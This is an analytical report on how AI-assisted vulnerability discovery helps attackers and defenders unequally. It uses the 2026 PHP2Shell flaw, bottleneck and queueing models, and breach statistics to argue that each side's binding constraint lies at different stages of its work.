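# Which Side's Bottleneck a Dual-Use AI Capability Relieves: Attackers, Defenders and Their Binding Constraints

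## The work of attackers and defenders, from a vulnerability to its use or repair

In computer security, a dual-use capability is a skill of an AI system that serves both attack and defence. The usual example is finding vulnerabilities, which are defects in software that an attacker could use. Finding one is as useful to someone who wants to repair the software as to someone who wants to break into it. AI developers test this skill and report a score, but the score doesn't measure how much the skill helps each side, because finding a vulnerability is only one part of a longer job, and that job is different for attackers and defenders.

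### A flaw in PHP

PHP is the programming language behind a majority of the world's websites. In August 2026, security researchers working with AI showed that an outsider could, without logging in, take control of servers running PHP. The flaw, one of a pair nicknamed PHP2Shell, was in how PHP handles memory. PHP limits the memory each visitor's request may use. A request that hit the limit at a particular moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP would later treat as valid, corrupting its own memory. An attacker who carefully controls the corruption can make the server run the attacker's commands, known as remote code execution.

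CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) credited researchers using an OpenAI model with identifying the weakness. But the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer paid by the foundation, a nonprofit, first noticed the memory problem in 2024 while repairing something else. PHP's security team suspected that somebody might be able to exploit it, but nobody knew how. The team drafted several repairs and disliked all of them because some would have broken existing programs, some risked giving attackers a new way to crash servers, and some needed changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair. The few people who knew that part of PHP well had other duties, and the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls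 "a structural failure".

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working takeover with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. The flaw was already known, but the audits proved that it could lead to a takeover. Given that proof, the foundation's security staff made the repair their first priority.

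The finding had not yet changed any server. An attacker who had it would still have needed a method that worked reliably outside a laboratory, a list of servers worth attacking, and a plan for what to do once inside. The defenders had to choose a repair, write and test it, share it secretly with the largest hosting companies, publish it, and then hope that everyone else running PHP would install it.

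On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online, and the developers brought the release forward to 21 October. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that the foundation also complained that the security company Chainguard had published the fix early. Any attacker could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

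Some attackers had needed neither leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaw to 17 October. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the flaw before attackers did, and the known dates agree with it. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks that a few highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaw on their own, in which case the date they found it is unknown. Either way, attackers were trying to use the flaw before defenders had finished their work.

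The attacks that followed were milder than many people had feared. Arghire describes mass activity soon after the release, while Whittaker says there was no initial wave of mass hacks because the secrecy largely held and the flaws were hard to exploit. The two accounts are compatible because attempts do not always succeed. A few attackers did succeed. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in several countries, compromised firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government.

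### The two sequences

Below, a stage is one step in the sequence of work that an attacker or a defender must complete. The table shows the two sequences side by side, but stages in the same row need not happen at the same time. An attacker may be building an exploit while the defender is still verifying a report, or long after the patch is out.

| | Attacker | Defender | Who does the defensive work |
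|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a target | Find the vulnerability | Outside researchers, software makers |
| 2 | Find a way in | Verify that it is real and serious | The finder, then the software maker |
| 3 | Build an exploit | Report it in private | The finder |
| 4 | Get the exploit to the target | Write and test a repair | The software maker |
| 5 | Stay undetected | Release the patch | The software maker and distributors |
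| 6 | Turn access into money, information or damage | Install the patch | The organisation that runs the software |
| 7 | | Monitor for attacks and for faults in the repair | Both |

Attackers do not always need a software flaw to get in. They can also use a stolen password or deceive an employee with a false email. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak security, notes that most stages of an attack, from picking targets to writing the deceptive messages, used to require skilled people, and predicts that AI will reduce that need.

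An attacker who gets in through a vulnerability needs an exploit, a working method of using it. Some exploits are much harder to develop than others. An explainer by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, contrasts simple flaws in web applications, for which a few lines of code are often enough, with memory flaws like those in PHP. To exploit a memory flaw, the attacker may have to arrange the target's memory beforehand and get past protections that do not appear in the flawed code. CSET also judged that AI models could not produce the harder kind of exploit in one attempt. That judgment is now dated, because the AI-assisted work on PHP in 2026 produced working exploits for such a flaw.

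Delivery depends on how the target is configured. In one common PHP configuration, any visitor's request could trigger the memory flaw before the website's own code had started to run. In another, the developers confirmed a takeover only through particular application code, so an attacker would have to learn what the application did. Staying undetected depends partly on skill. A crashed server attracts attention, so a carefully written exploit restores the program to working order afterwards. Attackers get what they want in the last stage. A criminal may encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom, and an intelligence service may copy documents unnoticed for years.

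A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when attackers use it. PHP2Shell was a zero-day on 17 October and stopped being one on 21 October, but an unpatched server was in the same danger on both dates. The US cybersecurity agency's public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This report later uses it as a source of data, because most vulnerabilities never lead to a confirmed attack.

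The defender's sequence also begins with discovery, but the next step is verification, which takes more labour than an outsider might expect. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member must read each report, try to reproduce it and check it against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability before the team gives a verdict. The team also needs to know which input an attacker controls and what the attacker gains, since that determines the severity. AI tools have made reports easy to write, but a false report takes as long to rule out as a true one takes to confirm. The team now uses AI to test whether a claimed attack would work and to group reports with a common cause, but a person still makes each decision and writes or reviews each patch.

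Finders can take over some of this work. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes an engineer who scanned other people's PHP projects with AI and prepared a demonstration of each finding. Each project's maintainers then judged whether it was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a mistake. Finders send such reports privately, because a public report would alert attackers to the vulnerability before a fix exists, and the finder and the recipient have to agree on a publication date.

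According to the CSET explainer, a good patch removes the root cause of a vulnerability along every path through the code that leads to it, rather than only blocking the attack that was demonstrated. It must also avoid slowing the program or breaking something else. Skill at building exploits helps with repair because trying to break a patch is a way to test it, but a failed attempt does little to show that the patch is complete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP had to issue a further patch in November 2026 because its first repair of PHP2Shell was incomplete, so everybody who had installed the October release had to install another.

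### Who the defender is

Defenders include several parties who do not work for one another. The distinction between those who make software and those who run it matters most in later sections.

Software makers are responsible for patch development, which means writing and releasing the repair. They include large companies with security departments and open-source projects, whose code anyone may use for free. The people who look after open-source projects are called maintainers, and many are unpaid. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) includes a model first reply to someone who reports a vulnerability, in which the maintainer mentions doing this work in their spare time.

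An operator is an organisation that runs software, usually written by others, and has to install the patches. Hospitals, ministries, shops and web-hosting companies are all operators. Their task, patch deployment, starts with finding out what software they run. After the PHP release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had arrived. Some companies and governments defended themselves by taking their websites offline, which was expensive.

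In *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026), the hosting company Reclaim Hosting says it put temporary protections in place on the day of the release and patched all its shared and managed hosting within a day. The official fix covered only recent versions of PHP, so the company moved managed sites on older versions to a newer one, which can disrupt a working website. Customers who ran their own PHP on its cloud service had to protect their own sites. Reclaim Hosting is a competent operator whose whole business is running web servers, whereas a small firm may not know that its accounting system contains PHP and needs the patch.

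In security, coverage is the share of a defender's systems or code that somebody has examined or protected. Reclaim Hosting could reach full coverage on the servers it managed but could only urge its cloud customers to do the same. Software makers cannot install a patch for anyone once they have released it. If they leave a flaw unrepaired, even an operator who is good at installing patches can only block it or switch the software off.

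Attackers vary just as much. A criminal group that wants money can attack whichever victim is easiest and move on if the attack fails. A state agency may want access to one particular network, and may have the staff and patience to spend months on it. When an exploit is hard to build, as the PHP exploits were, the agency may still build one while most criminals wait for somebody to publish a working version.

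### Capability score, uplift and binding constraint

A capability score is an AI system's success rate on a set of test tasks. Testers might, for example, give it programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds. Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with the AI than without it, measured in the outcome they want. For a criminal group that might be successful extortions, for a maintainer it is repaired vulnerabilities, and for an operator it is machines that attackers can no longer enter. Unlike a capability score, uplift also depends on who is using the AI and what else they have to get done.

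The binding constraint, or bottleneck, connects the two. It is the stage or resource whose relief would raise the final outcome most, and relief anywhere else adds little or nothing. Two terms from the study of production help identify it. Throughput is the number of completed outcomes per unit of time, such as patches installed per week. A backlog is work that has arrived at a stage but that nobody has done yet. Daubois acknowledges a backlog of security reports at PHP. The same AI model might lengthen that backlog by sending the team more reports or shorten it by weeding out false ones, depending on who was using it. In economics, a shadow price is what one more unit of a scarce resource would be worth to the party that lacks it. For PHP in 2024, another suspected flaw was worth very little, while another expert on the engine's memory management was worth a lot.

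This report examines the claim that the same capability score can correspond to very different amounts of uplift for attackers and defenders, because different stages hold them back. The opposing view, that the score fairly measures the help to both sides, has some support. Both sides read the same code, and an attacker can no longer use a flaw that a defender has found and repaired first. Defenders also need offensive skills to prove that a flaw is dangerous and to check that a patch holds. If the later stages were quick and easy for everyone, the score would be a fair measure for both sides.

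PHP2Shell partly supports each view. The developers knew of the memory problem for about two years and did not repair it, so a better tool for noticing suspicious code would have gained them almost nothing in that period. A demonstrated exploit, which AI helped to produce, prompted the repair. This supports the rival view, because a skill that most people would class as offensive relieved the defenders' constraint. From August to October, the constraint was choosing, writing and coordinating the repair. After 21 October it lay with the operators, whom no further discovery about that flaw could help. PHP was also luckier than most projects, because it had a foundation that could pay people to work on the problem full time and access to AI models that their developers reserve for approved defenders.

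### The offence-defence balance

Security scholars have long asked whether attackers or defenders get more from additional investment, and they call the answer the offence-defence balance. The traditional view is that the balance in cyberspace favours attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, restates the reasoning that defenders must secure everything they own, while an attacker has to succeed only once.

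That argument looks incomplete against the table of stages, since an attacker who has got in once still has to stay in and profit. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects the arguments for each side's advantage and concludes that no single answer exists, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. In one of its examples, AI makes every kind of cyber activity drastically cheaper. Defenders might save the most, because they currently spend much more than attackers, but attackers might use their own savings to attack more often. If the additional attacks stole more data but shut down fewer vital systems, it would be hard to say which side had gained.

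One scenario that worries Lohn is that AI gives both attackers and defenders new capabilities, but defenders struggle to use theirs for practical or organisational reasons. His example is patching, which can require operators to stop and restart systems that people depend on. This is an early form of the claim about binding constraints. That claim is easier to test than the overall balance between attackers and defenders, because an assessor can measure how much more work one capability lets one party finish at one stage.

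## Why equal skill can give unequal uplift

Suppose attackers and defenders use an AI system equally well, and it makes both ten times faster at finding vulnerabilities. How much more each side gets done still depends on the rest of its work. A few simple models from manufacturing, computing and economics quantify the difference. The examples use invented weekly rates, working days and prices.

### Stages in series

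When work passes through several stages, the line as a whole can finish no more than its slowest stage lets through. If the stages can handle c₁, c₂, …, cₙ items a week, then:

throughput = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Economists call this a Leontief production function, or more plainly, the minimum rule. In this example, a software maker and an operator work together as one defender. Each week they can find 20 vulnerabilities, verify 8, repair 4 and install patches for 3, so they complete 3. An attacker can find 1 vulnerability a week, build exploits for 4 and run 12 operations, so the attacker completes 1. The table shows how being able to find ten times as many vulnerabilities affects each of them, and another defender who finds few but has plenty of capacity for the later steps.

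| | Finding, per week | Capacity of the later stages | Completed before | Completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded defender | 20 → 200 | verify 8, repair 4, install 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacker | 1 → 10 | build exploits 4, run operations 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Defender with spare capacity | 1 → 10 | verify 5, repair 5, install 5 | 1 | 5 |

The overloaded defender gains nothing but a longer list. Unverified reports used to pile up at 12 a week and now pile up at 192. The attacker's output rises fourfold, at which point building exploits becomes the slowest stage. The defender with spare capacity gains fivefold, more than the attacker does, so nothing in the rule itself favours attack. In general, making the slowest stage s times faster multiplies output by

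min(s, next-smallest capacity / smallest capacity)

and making any other stage faster leaves output where it was.

The rule works only if every capacity is measured in the same unit. In the example, the attacker uses each vulnerability in one operation. But an exploit for common software may work against many victims. If each exploit could be used in 12 operations, finding one vulnerability a week would already keep the attacker fully occupied, and finding ten times as many would not help the attacker either.

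Factory managers know this reasoning as the theory of constraints, which Eliyahu Goldratt set out in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Goal*, a set of lecture slides on the novel, describes a production line whose departments A, B and C can process 100, 75 and 110 units a week, with a profit of $100 on each finished unit. Spending $100,000 on department B would let it process 25 more units a week and save $20,000 a year in labour. B's manager counts only the labour savings and expects to recover the money in five years, but the factory would recover it in eight or nine months because the extra units bring in $130,000 a year. Because B limits the line's output, capacity for one more unit has a shadow price of $100 there and zero in A and C. After the purchase, B can process 100 units a week, the same as A, so adding still more capacity at B alone would be worth nothing.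 Goldratt's maxim for departments like A and C is "An hour saved at a non-bottleneck is a mirage." A capability score has the same limitation as the manager's calculation, because it covers only one stage.

### When the same people do every stage

The minimum rule suits a line with different people at each stage. A lone maintainer or a small criminal group does the stages one after another, and hours saved on one become available for the others. For them the useful formula is Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

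1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a defender needs 100 days to deal with a batch of vulnerabilities and spends 5 of those days finding them. If AI makes that step ten times as fast, it takes half a day and the total falls to 95.5 days, so the defender works about 1.05 times as fast. An attacker also needs 100 days, but spends 80 of them finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. The same speed-up cuts the 80 days to 8 and the total to 28, so the attacker works about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI cut the time for these steps to zero, the defender would work only about 1.05 times as fast as before, and the attacker 5 times as fast.

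The law dates from 1967, when the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl argued against building computers from many processors working side by side, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He calculated that even if designers cut this housekeeping by half or a little more, it would limit the machine to five to seven times its sequential speed. He concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part improved by nearly as much. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) states the law for improvements to any part of a system. If a program spends 75% of its time in one function, making that function infinitely fast makes the program at most four times as fast.

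*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people working with AI agents. The agents divide the routine subtasks among themselves, but the human thinking needed for whatever is new in the task limits the speedup. The paper also mentions Gustafson's law as a counterpoint: people with faster tools can take on more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. This helps a researcher who scans ten times as many projects for flaws, because AI speeds up the additional work. It helps a maintainer much less, because every additional flaw needs a repair, and repairs take as long as before.

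### When findings wait in a queue

A maintainer who can repair 4 vulnerabilities a week and receives 3 seems to have time to spare. But reports arrive irregularly and some repairs take far longer than others, so a queue forms anyway. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It has one repairer, reports that arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, and repair times that vary at random (following an exponential distribution) around an average of 1/μ weeks. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from a report's arrival to its completed repair is

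1 / (μ − λ)

The average number of open reports is that time multiplied by λ (Little's law). With a capacity of 4 repairs a week, the results are as follows.

| Reports per week | Mean time to repair | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 week | 3 |
| 3.8 | 5 weeks | 19 |
| 3.93 | about 14 weeks | about 56 |
| 4 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Increasing the number of reports by about a quarter, from 3 to 3.8, makes everyone wait five times as long. More findings can therefore do harm, because a dangerous vulnerability may wait behind trivial ones until somebody sorts the list, and sorting uses the same scarce hours as repairs. Joining the queue doesn't make a flaw itself any worse, since it would also be unrepaired if nobody had found it.

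Disclosure deadlines are another source of harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, explains that finders commonly give a maintainer 90 days before they publish the details of a flaw. This custom is based on the assumption that flaws are hard to find, so nobody else is likely to find the same one in the meantime. At 3.93 reports a week, the mean repair takes longer than 90 days, so finders who kept to the deadline would publish many unpatched flaws. The damage would depend on how quickly attackers could use them.

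Real queues behave roughly like this. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) found that items took about three times as long to resolve when work arrived at least as fast as people completed it as they did in shrinking queues. The mean resolution time was 10.7 times the median, so a few very old items dominate the average. The comparison doesn't prove that the queue caused the delay, since unusually hard repairs could cause both slow resolution and a queue that doesn't shrink.

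*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) fitted a queue model to more than 4,000 vulnerabilities that Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found in open-source projects. The model closely reproduced the size of the backlog over time. But the M/M/1 version is probably too optimistic. According to *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026), vulnerabilities and patches come in bursts and some delays are extreme, both of which lengthen the average wait.

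The harm may reverse over a long enough period. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) divides a vulnerability's lifespan into the time before discovery, the wait in the queue, and the repair. Every vulnerability eventually reaches the queue, so in the long run reports arrive as fast as programmers create vulnerabilities, however good the finders are. Better finding therefore shortens the time before discovery without lengthening the wait.

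The transition to faster discovery is the difficult part. Suppose programmers create 3 flaws a week, each flaw goes undiscovered for 50 weeks on average, and maintainers can repair 4 a week. At any time, about 150 flaws are undiscovered. If AI cuts the 50 weeks to 5, the number of undiscovered flaws eventually falls to 15, and the average flaw lasts 6 weeks instead of 51, including a week for repair. But maintainers must first repair the other 135. New flaws take up 3 of their 4 weekly repairs, so clearing this backlog takes more than two and a half years.

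Even that assumes a constant supply of flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a stock of flaws that frequent releases and updates keep refilling. The queue of flaws awaiting repair stays stable only while average arrivals remain below average repair capacity. Arrivals rise permanently if faster programming creates more flaws, or if many of the flaws now being found are ones people would never have caught.

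Factories commonly inspect parts before they reach the bottleneck machine, so that it doesn't spend time on defective ones. For maintainers, the equivalent is filtering out false reports before a person reads them.

### When there is another way in

An attacker has to complete every stage of an attack but needs only one way in, so the cheapest route determines the cost of a break-in. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of company costs $5,000 with a software exploit and $1,000 with a stolen password. An attacker who cares only about cost uses the password. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit to a third, or $1,667, the attacker still uses the password and saves nothing. If AI cuts it to a tenth, or $500, the attacker switches to the exploit and the cost of a break-in halves.

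*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds the same choice into a model of economic growth. A farmer can till the soil by hand, with an ox or with a tractor, and uses only the cheapest method.

Stolen passwords limit defenders' gains too. Suppose the exploit costs $500 and better patching raises the price to $5,000. The attacker goes back to using a stolen password for $1,000, so a tenfold rise in the cost of exploits only doubles the cost of a break-in. At a company where stolen passwords don't work, perhaps because it requires a second proof of identity, an AI system that cuts the exploit's price from $5,000 to $1,667 cuts the cost of a break-in by two-thirds, but the same system saves the attacker nothing at a company where the $1,000 password works.

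### When one input can replace another

Under the minimum rule, no amount of extra finding makes up for a missing repairer. Real work is more flexible than that. A report with a working demonstration and a draft patch takes a maintainer less time than a vague one, so effort by the finder can replace some effort later. Economists describe this flexibility with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution (CES). In a simple version from Jones and Tonetti, output Y depends on the amounts Yᵢ of the separate tasks:

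Y = ( Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to computing power and researchers' labour. It follows the usual convention of calling inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when σ is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula takes the Cobb–Douglas form, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. As σ approaches zero, the formula turns into the minimum rule. Jones and Tonetti point out that whenever σ is below 1, output cannot exceed the amount of any one task, even if the amounts of all the others are infinite.

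When σ is 0.5 and each task is weighted by its share of the time, the CES formula is exactly Amdahl's law, so the 100-day examples are easy to extend. In those examples, the work that speeds up has a weight of 5% for the defender and 80% for the attacker. The table shows how much a tenfold speed-up of that work helps each side as substitution becomes easier.

| σ | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
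| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.05 times | 3.6 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.12 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 1.23 times | 7.5 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.45 times | 8.2 times |

So the objection is correct that relieving a constraint other than the bottleneck has some value. Both sides gain more as σ rises, but the attacker stays far ahead even with perfect substitution, because the AI speeds up most of the attacker's work and little of the defender's. If the weights were swapped, the defender would be ahead by the same margin.

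Values of σ vary considerably across other kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines the mental and physical inputs to research in Cobb–Douglas form (σ = 1), with a weight of 0.7 on mental work because labour makes up around 70% of research spending. Ten times as much mental work would then give about five times as much research effort. Neither value comes from security work, and even one that did could mislead. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, from a debate about AI and remote work, argues that a high overall elasticity today does not rule out a bottleneck. The same caution applies to patching, where better reports may save a maintainer many hours but cannot replace the work of installing the patch.

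### When the bottleneck moves

In Goldratt's method, managers identify the constraint, get as much out of it as they can, fit all other work around it, add capacity there, and then look for the new constraint that will have replaced it. Growth diagnostics uses a similar search to find what holds back a country's economy. In the weekly example, a tenfold rise in finding moved the attacker's constraint to building exploits. Another tenfold rise in finding would not increase the number of operations, but an AI that also tripled exploit-building would take the attacker from 4 operations a week to 10.

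The time version works the same way. The attacker's remaining 20 days were a fifth of the work before the speed-up and are 71% of it afterwards, so a second tenfold speed-up would cut the total only from 28 days to 20.8, making the whole job about 1.35 times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes this pattern in AI research. As the automated tasks get faster, the tasks that only people can do take up a growing share of the cost and eventually set the overall pace.

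An estimate of uplift can therefore go out of date even if the AI system stays the same. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) concludes, from the results of Anthropic's Mythos model and its work on the Firefox browser, that the bottleneck is shifting from mechanical search to judging which flaws an attacker could exploit, deciding which to repair first, and producing lasting repairs. The paper proposes measuring progress by accepted security improvements per dollar and per hour of a maintainer's time, rather than by candidate reports.

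Relieving one stage also changes how much output rises when another is relieved. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows this for automation in general. The overloaded defender, who can repair 4 and install 3, gains nothing from doubling repair alone. Doubling installation alone raises output from 3 to 4, and doubling both raises it to 6. Scoring an AI system's help at each stage and averaging the results would hide this interaction. Gans and Goldfarb similarly criticize indices that add up how exposed each task in a job is to automation.

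General AI systems pose a more serious problem for the argument, because one model may find flaws, write exploits, draft patches and test them. If it made every stage on both sides ten times faster, both sides would produce ten times as much and their uplift would be equal. Uplift can be unequal only if some stages speed up less than others. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to this point, because economists regard such weak links as serious constraints.

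Economic history suggests that the range of tasks automated matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American private business had automated no new tasks after 1950, while its existing machines kept improving, it would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT to estimate when businesses automated each task, a measurement they call "heroic". But it implies that assessors should watch for AI becoming able to do a new stage of the work at least as closely as they watch for higher scores on stages it can already do.

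At present, a skill that is useful at several stages can still help one side more than the other. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) observes that an AI agent good at detecting threats and one good at developing exploits would benefit different defenders and attackers. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects exploit-writing to help defenders mainly with verification and setting priorities, and otherwise to favour attackers strongly. If verification takes another 15 of the defender's 100 days and the AI speeds that up tenfold too, the defender's gain rises from 1.05 to 1.22, still far below the attacker's 3.6.

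Chauvin is more hopeful about finding vulnerabilities. Attackers can rely only on those that defenders have not also found, and when each side searches a small part of the code, the two seldom find the same ones. If software has 1,000 vulnerabilities and each side independently finds 5%, the attacker has 50, of which the defenders have found two or three. If AI raises both shares to 50%, the attacker has 500, of which the defenders have missed 250. At 90%, the attacker has 900, of which the defenders have missed only 90. An equal improvement in skill therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later. Two sides using the same AI model would probably overlap more than this, which would help the defenders further. But the defenders also have to repair what they find. If they can repair only 100 of the 900 they find, the attacker still has about 810 to use.

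### What cheap thinking leaves in place

If AI made all mental work cheap, physical and institutional limits would remain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. It finds that, with unlimited computing power, human labour remains necessary if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any price.

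Attacking and defending software both involve little physical work, but defenders have to change systems that other people are using. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* lists what slows patching inside a company, including divided ownership of systems, fixed hours for making changes, dependence on suppliers, and the risk that a patch breaks something. According to *SoK*, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. AI can speed up the testing of patches, but someone still has to agree to any restart a patch needs.

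Institutions also limit defenders' use of AI, and a defender who never adopts a tool gets no uplift from it, however well it scores. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standard ways to assure the quality of AI tools, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential, while attackers face no such constraint. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that predictions of defenders gaining from greater investment assume that companies will invest.

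A contest without these limits produced a much more even result. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend the same machines at the same time. When a defence counted only if it kept the service running, the agents' success at defending did not differ significantly from their success at breaking in. This doesn't prove the agents were equally good at both, but it fits the idea that the two jobs need similar skill and that much of the imbalance elsewhere comes from limits the contest left out, such as slow patching.

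*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a broader reason to expect AI to help destructive uses sooner than constructive ones. Building something requires every link in the chain to hold, while doing damage may require breaking only one, so weak links slow AI's benefits and may speed up its risks.

But an attack also has several stages, and it can fail at any of them. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI automation makes the least difference when state-backed attackers target large, well-funded organisations. These organisations tend to have larger networks, which produce more data for defensive AI to analyse.

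## What limits attackers

Before AI could do much of the work of an attack, the stage that held attackers back depended on what they wanted. The table covers three kinds of attacker: a state agency that wanted the messages on one official's phone, a ransomware group, and a fraudster who emptied many strangers' bank accounts. It shows what each probably had and lacked.

| Stage | State agency | Ransomware group | Mass fraudster |
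|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Fixed in advance | Many would do | Almost anyone would do |
| Find a way in | Scarce: a flaw with no patch | For sale | Stolen passwords are plentiful |
| Build an exploit | Scarce and expensive | Often public, sometimes unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Get it to the target | Must work on one well-protected device | Easy where operators have not patched | Unnecessary |
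| Stay undetected | For months or years | Until the files are encrypted | Until the money is out of reach |
| Get the money or information | Fairly easy once inside | Scarce: skilled intruders, victims who pay | Scarce: people to move the money |

These entries are inferences from breach investigations, price lists and criminals' advertisements. The evidence is weakest for the state agency, because outsiders rarely see its work.

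### How attackers get in

The 2026 edition of the yearly data breach report from Verizon, a US telecommunications company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. This put exploitation ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. The share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that some of this fall occurred because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to persuade someone to give access.

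Google's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on investigations by its security subsidiary Mandiant, has a similar figure. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32%, followed by voice phishing (deceptive phone calls) at 11%. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6%. But in Mandiant's investigations of cloud services, voice phishing led with 23% and exploits accounted for only 6%, according to SecurityWeek.

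About two-thirds of breaches began with something other than an exploit, and an AI system that only builds exploits would help those attackers only if it led them to switch to exploits. The other third doesn't prove that exploits were scarce, since attackers may use a method often because it is easy. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise in exploitation to organisations that patch known flaws too slowly, and notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

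Ransomware groups often use access that somebody else has already gained, as they did in 30% of the ransomware cases in *M-Trends 2026*. Some groups specialise in breaking into many organisations by cheap, indiscriminate methods and then sell or hand over the access. Help Net Security describes the same trade in stolen passwords, which lets ransomware groups buy access and concentrate on spreading through the network and extorting the victim. Cheaper vulnerability discovery might help the groups that sell access, and buyers would then pay less for it. How much that helps a buyer depends on how much of its budget goes on access and whether it has people free to work on more victims.

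### One published vulnerability in a hundred

VulnCheck, like the US government with its KEV catalogue, keeps a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities were published in 2025, and that VulnCheck knew of attacks using 422 of them, about 1%, by the end of the year. Attackers could read about all of these vulnerabilities without having to find them. If finding vulnerabilities had been the binding constraint for most attackers, they would probably have used far more of them.

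Exploit code was not obviously scarce either. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) counts more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of that year's vulnerabilities, although much of the code written by AI did not work or was fake. Attackers concentrated on a few flaws. Each of the 50 on VulnCheck's list of routine targets had at least 20 working public exploits. Firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network made up 28% of the products with newly exploited flaws. Attackers initially compromised more than 400 organisations through just four flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, which many companies use to share documents.

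The 1% figure makes attackers look better supplied than they were, because most published vulnerabilities are of little use to anyone. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google rated only about 3% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in August 2026 as high-risk. If the same share held in 2025, attackers had roughly 1,200 serious flaws to choose from, and the 422 flaws they used equal about a third of that number. The comparison is rough because attackers also use lower-risk flaws, but it suggests that useful flaws were much scarcer than the total implies.

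A published flaw is also less useful to an attacker than a secret one, since operators can start to patch it. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that, of the 884 vulnerabilities first seen exploited in 2025, attackers were using 29% on or before the day each was published. Ransomware groups used only a small number of new vulnerabilities that year, but more than half of those were discovered because somebody was already attacking with them. At least some criminals could therefore find or buy zero-days.

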